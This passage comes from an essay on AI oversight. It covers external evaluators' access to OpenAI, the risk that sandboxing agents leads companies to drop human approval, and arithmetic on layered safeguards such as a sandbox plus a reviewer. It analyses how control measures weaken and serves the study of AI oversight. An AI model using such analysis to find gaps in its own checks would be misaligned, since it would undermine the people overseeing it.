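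These assessments answer the objection only in part. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its report. Readers can judge the assessments by whether the assessors publish a result that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private.

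### Permission to take more risk

Good barriers may also encourage a company to give agents work it would otherwise consider too dangerous. Anthropic says that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight," and it offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without anyone approving its actions.

Anthropic can reply that it did not release Mythos Preview generally in April because it judged the possible damage too great. It expects broader release of models at that level to become appropriate once defenders have hardened critical systems. Unlike a rule against bad deployment decisions, a hard limit on damage also works after someone has made one. A company under commercial pressure may deploy its agents with or without such a limit.

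The objection is still right that companies can mistakenly count the same barrier twice. Suppose a sandbox fails to stop 2% of harmful actions and a reviewer misses 17% of them. If the failures are independent, 0.34% get past both. A manager who cites that figure and then drops the reviewer because the sandbox is so good raises the rate to 2%, about six times as high. A company can avoid this by retesting the remaining measures on their own whenever it widens access or lightens review.
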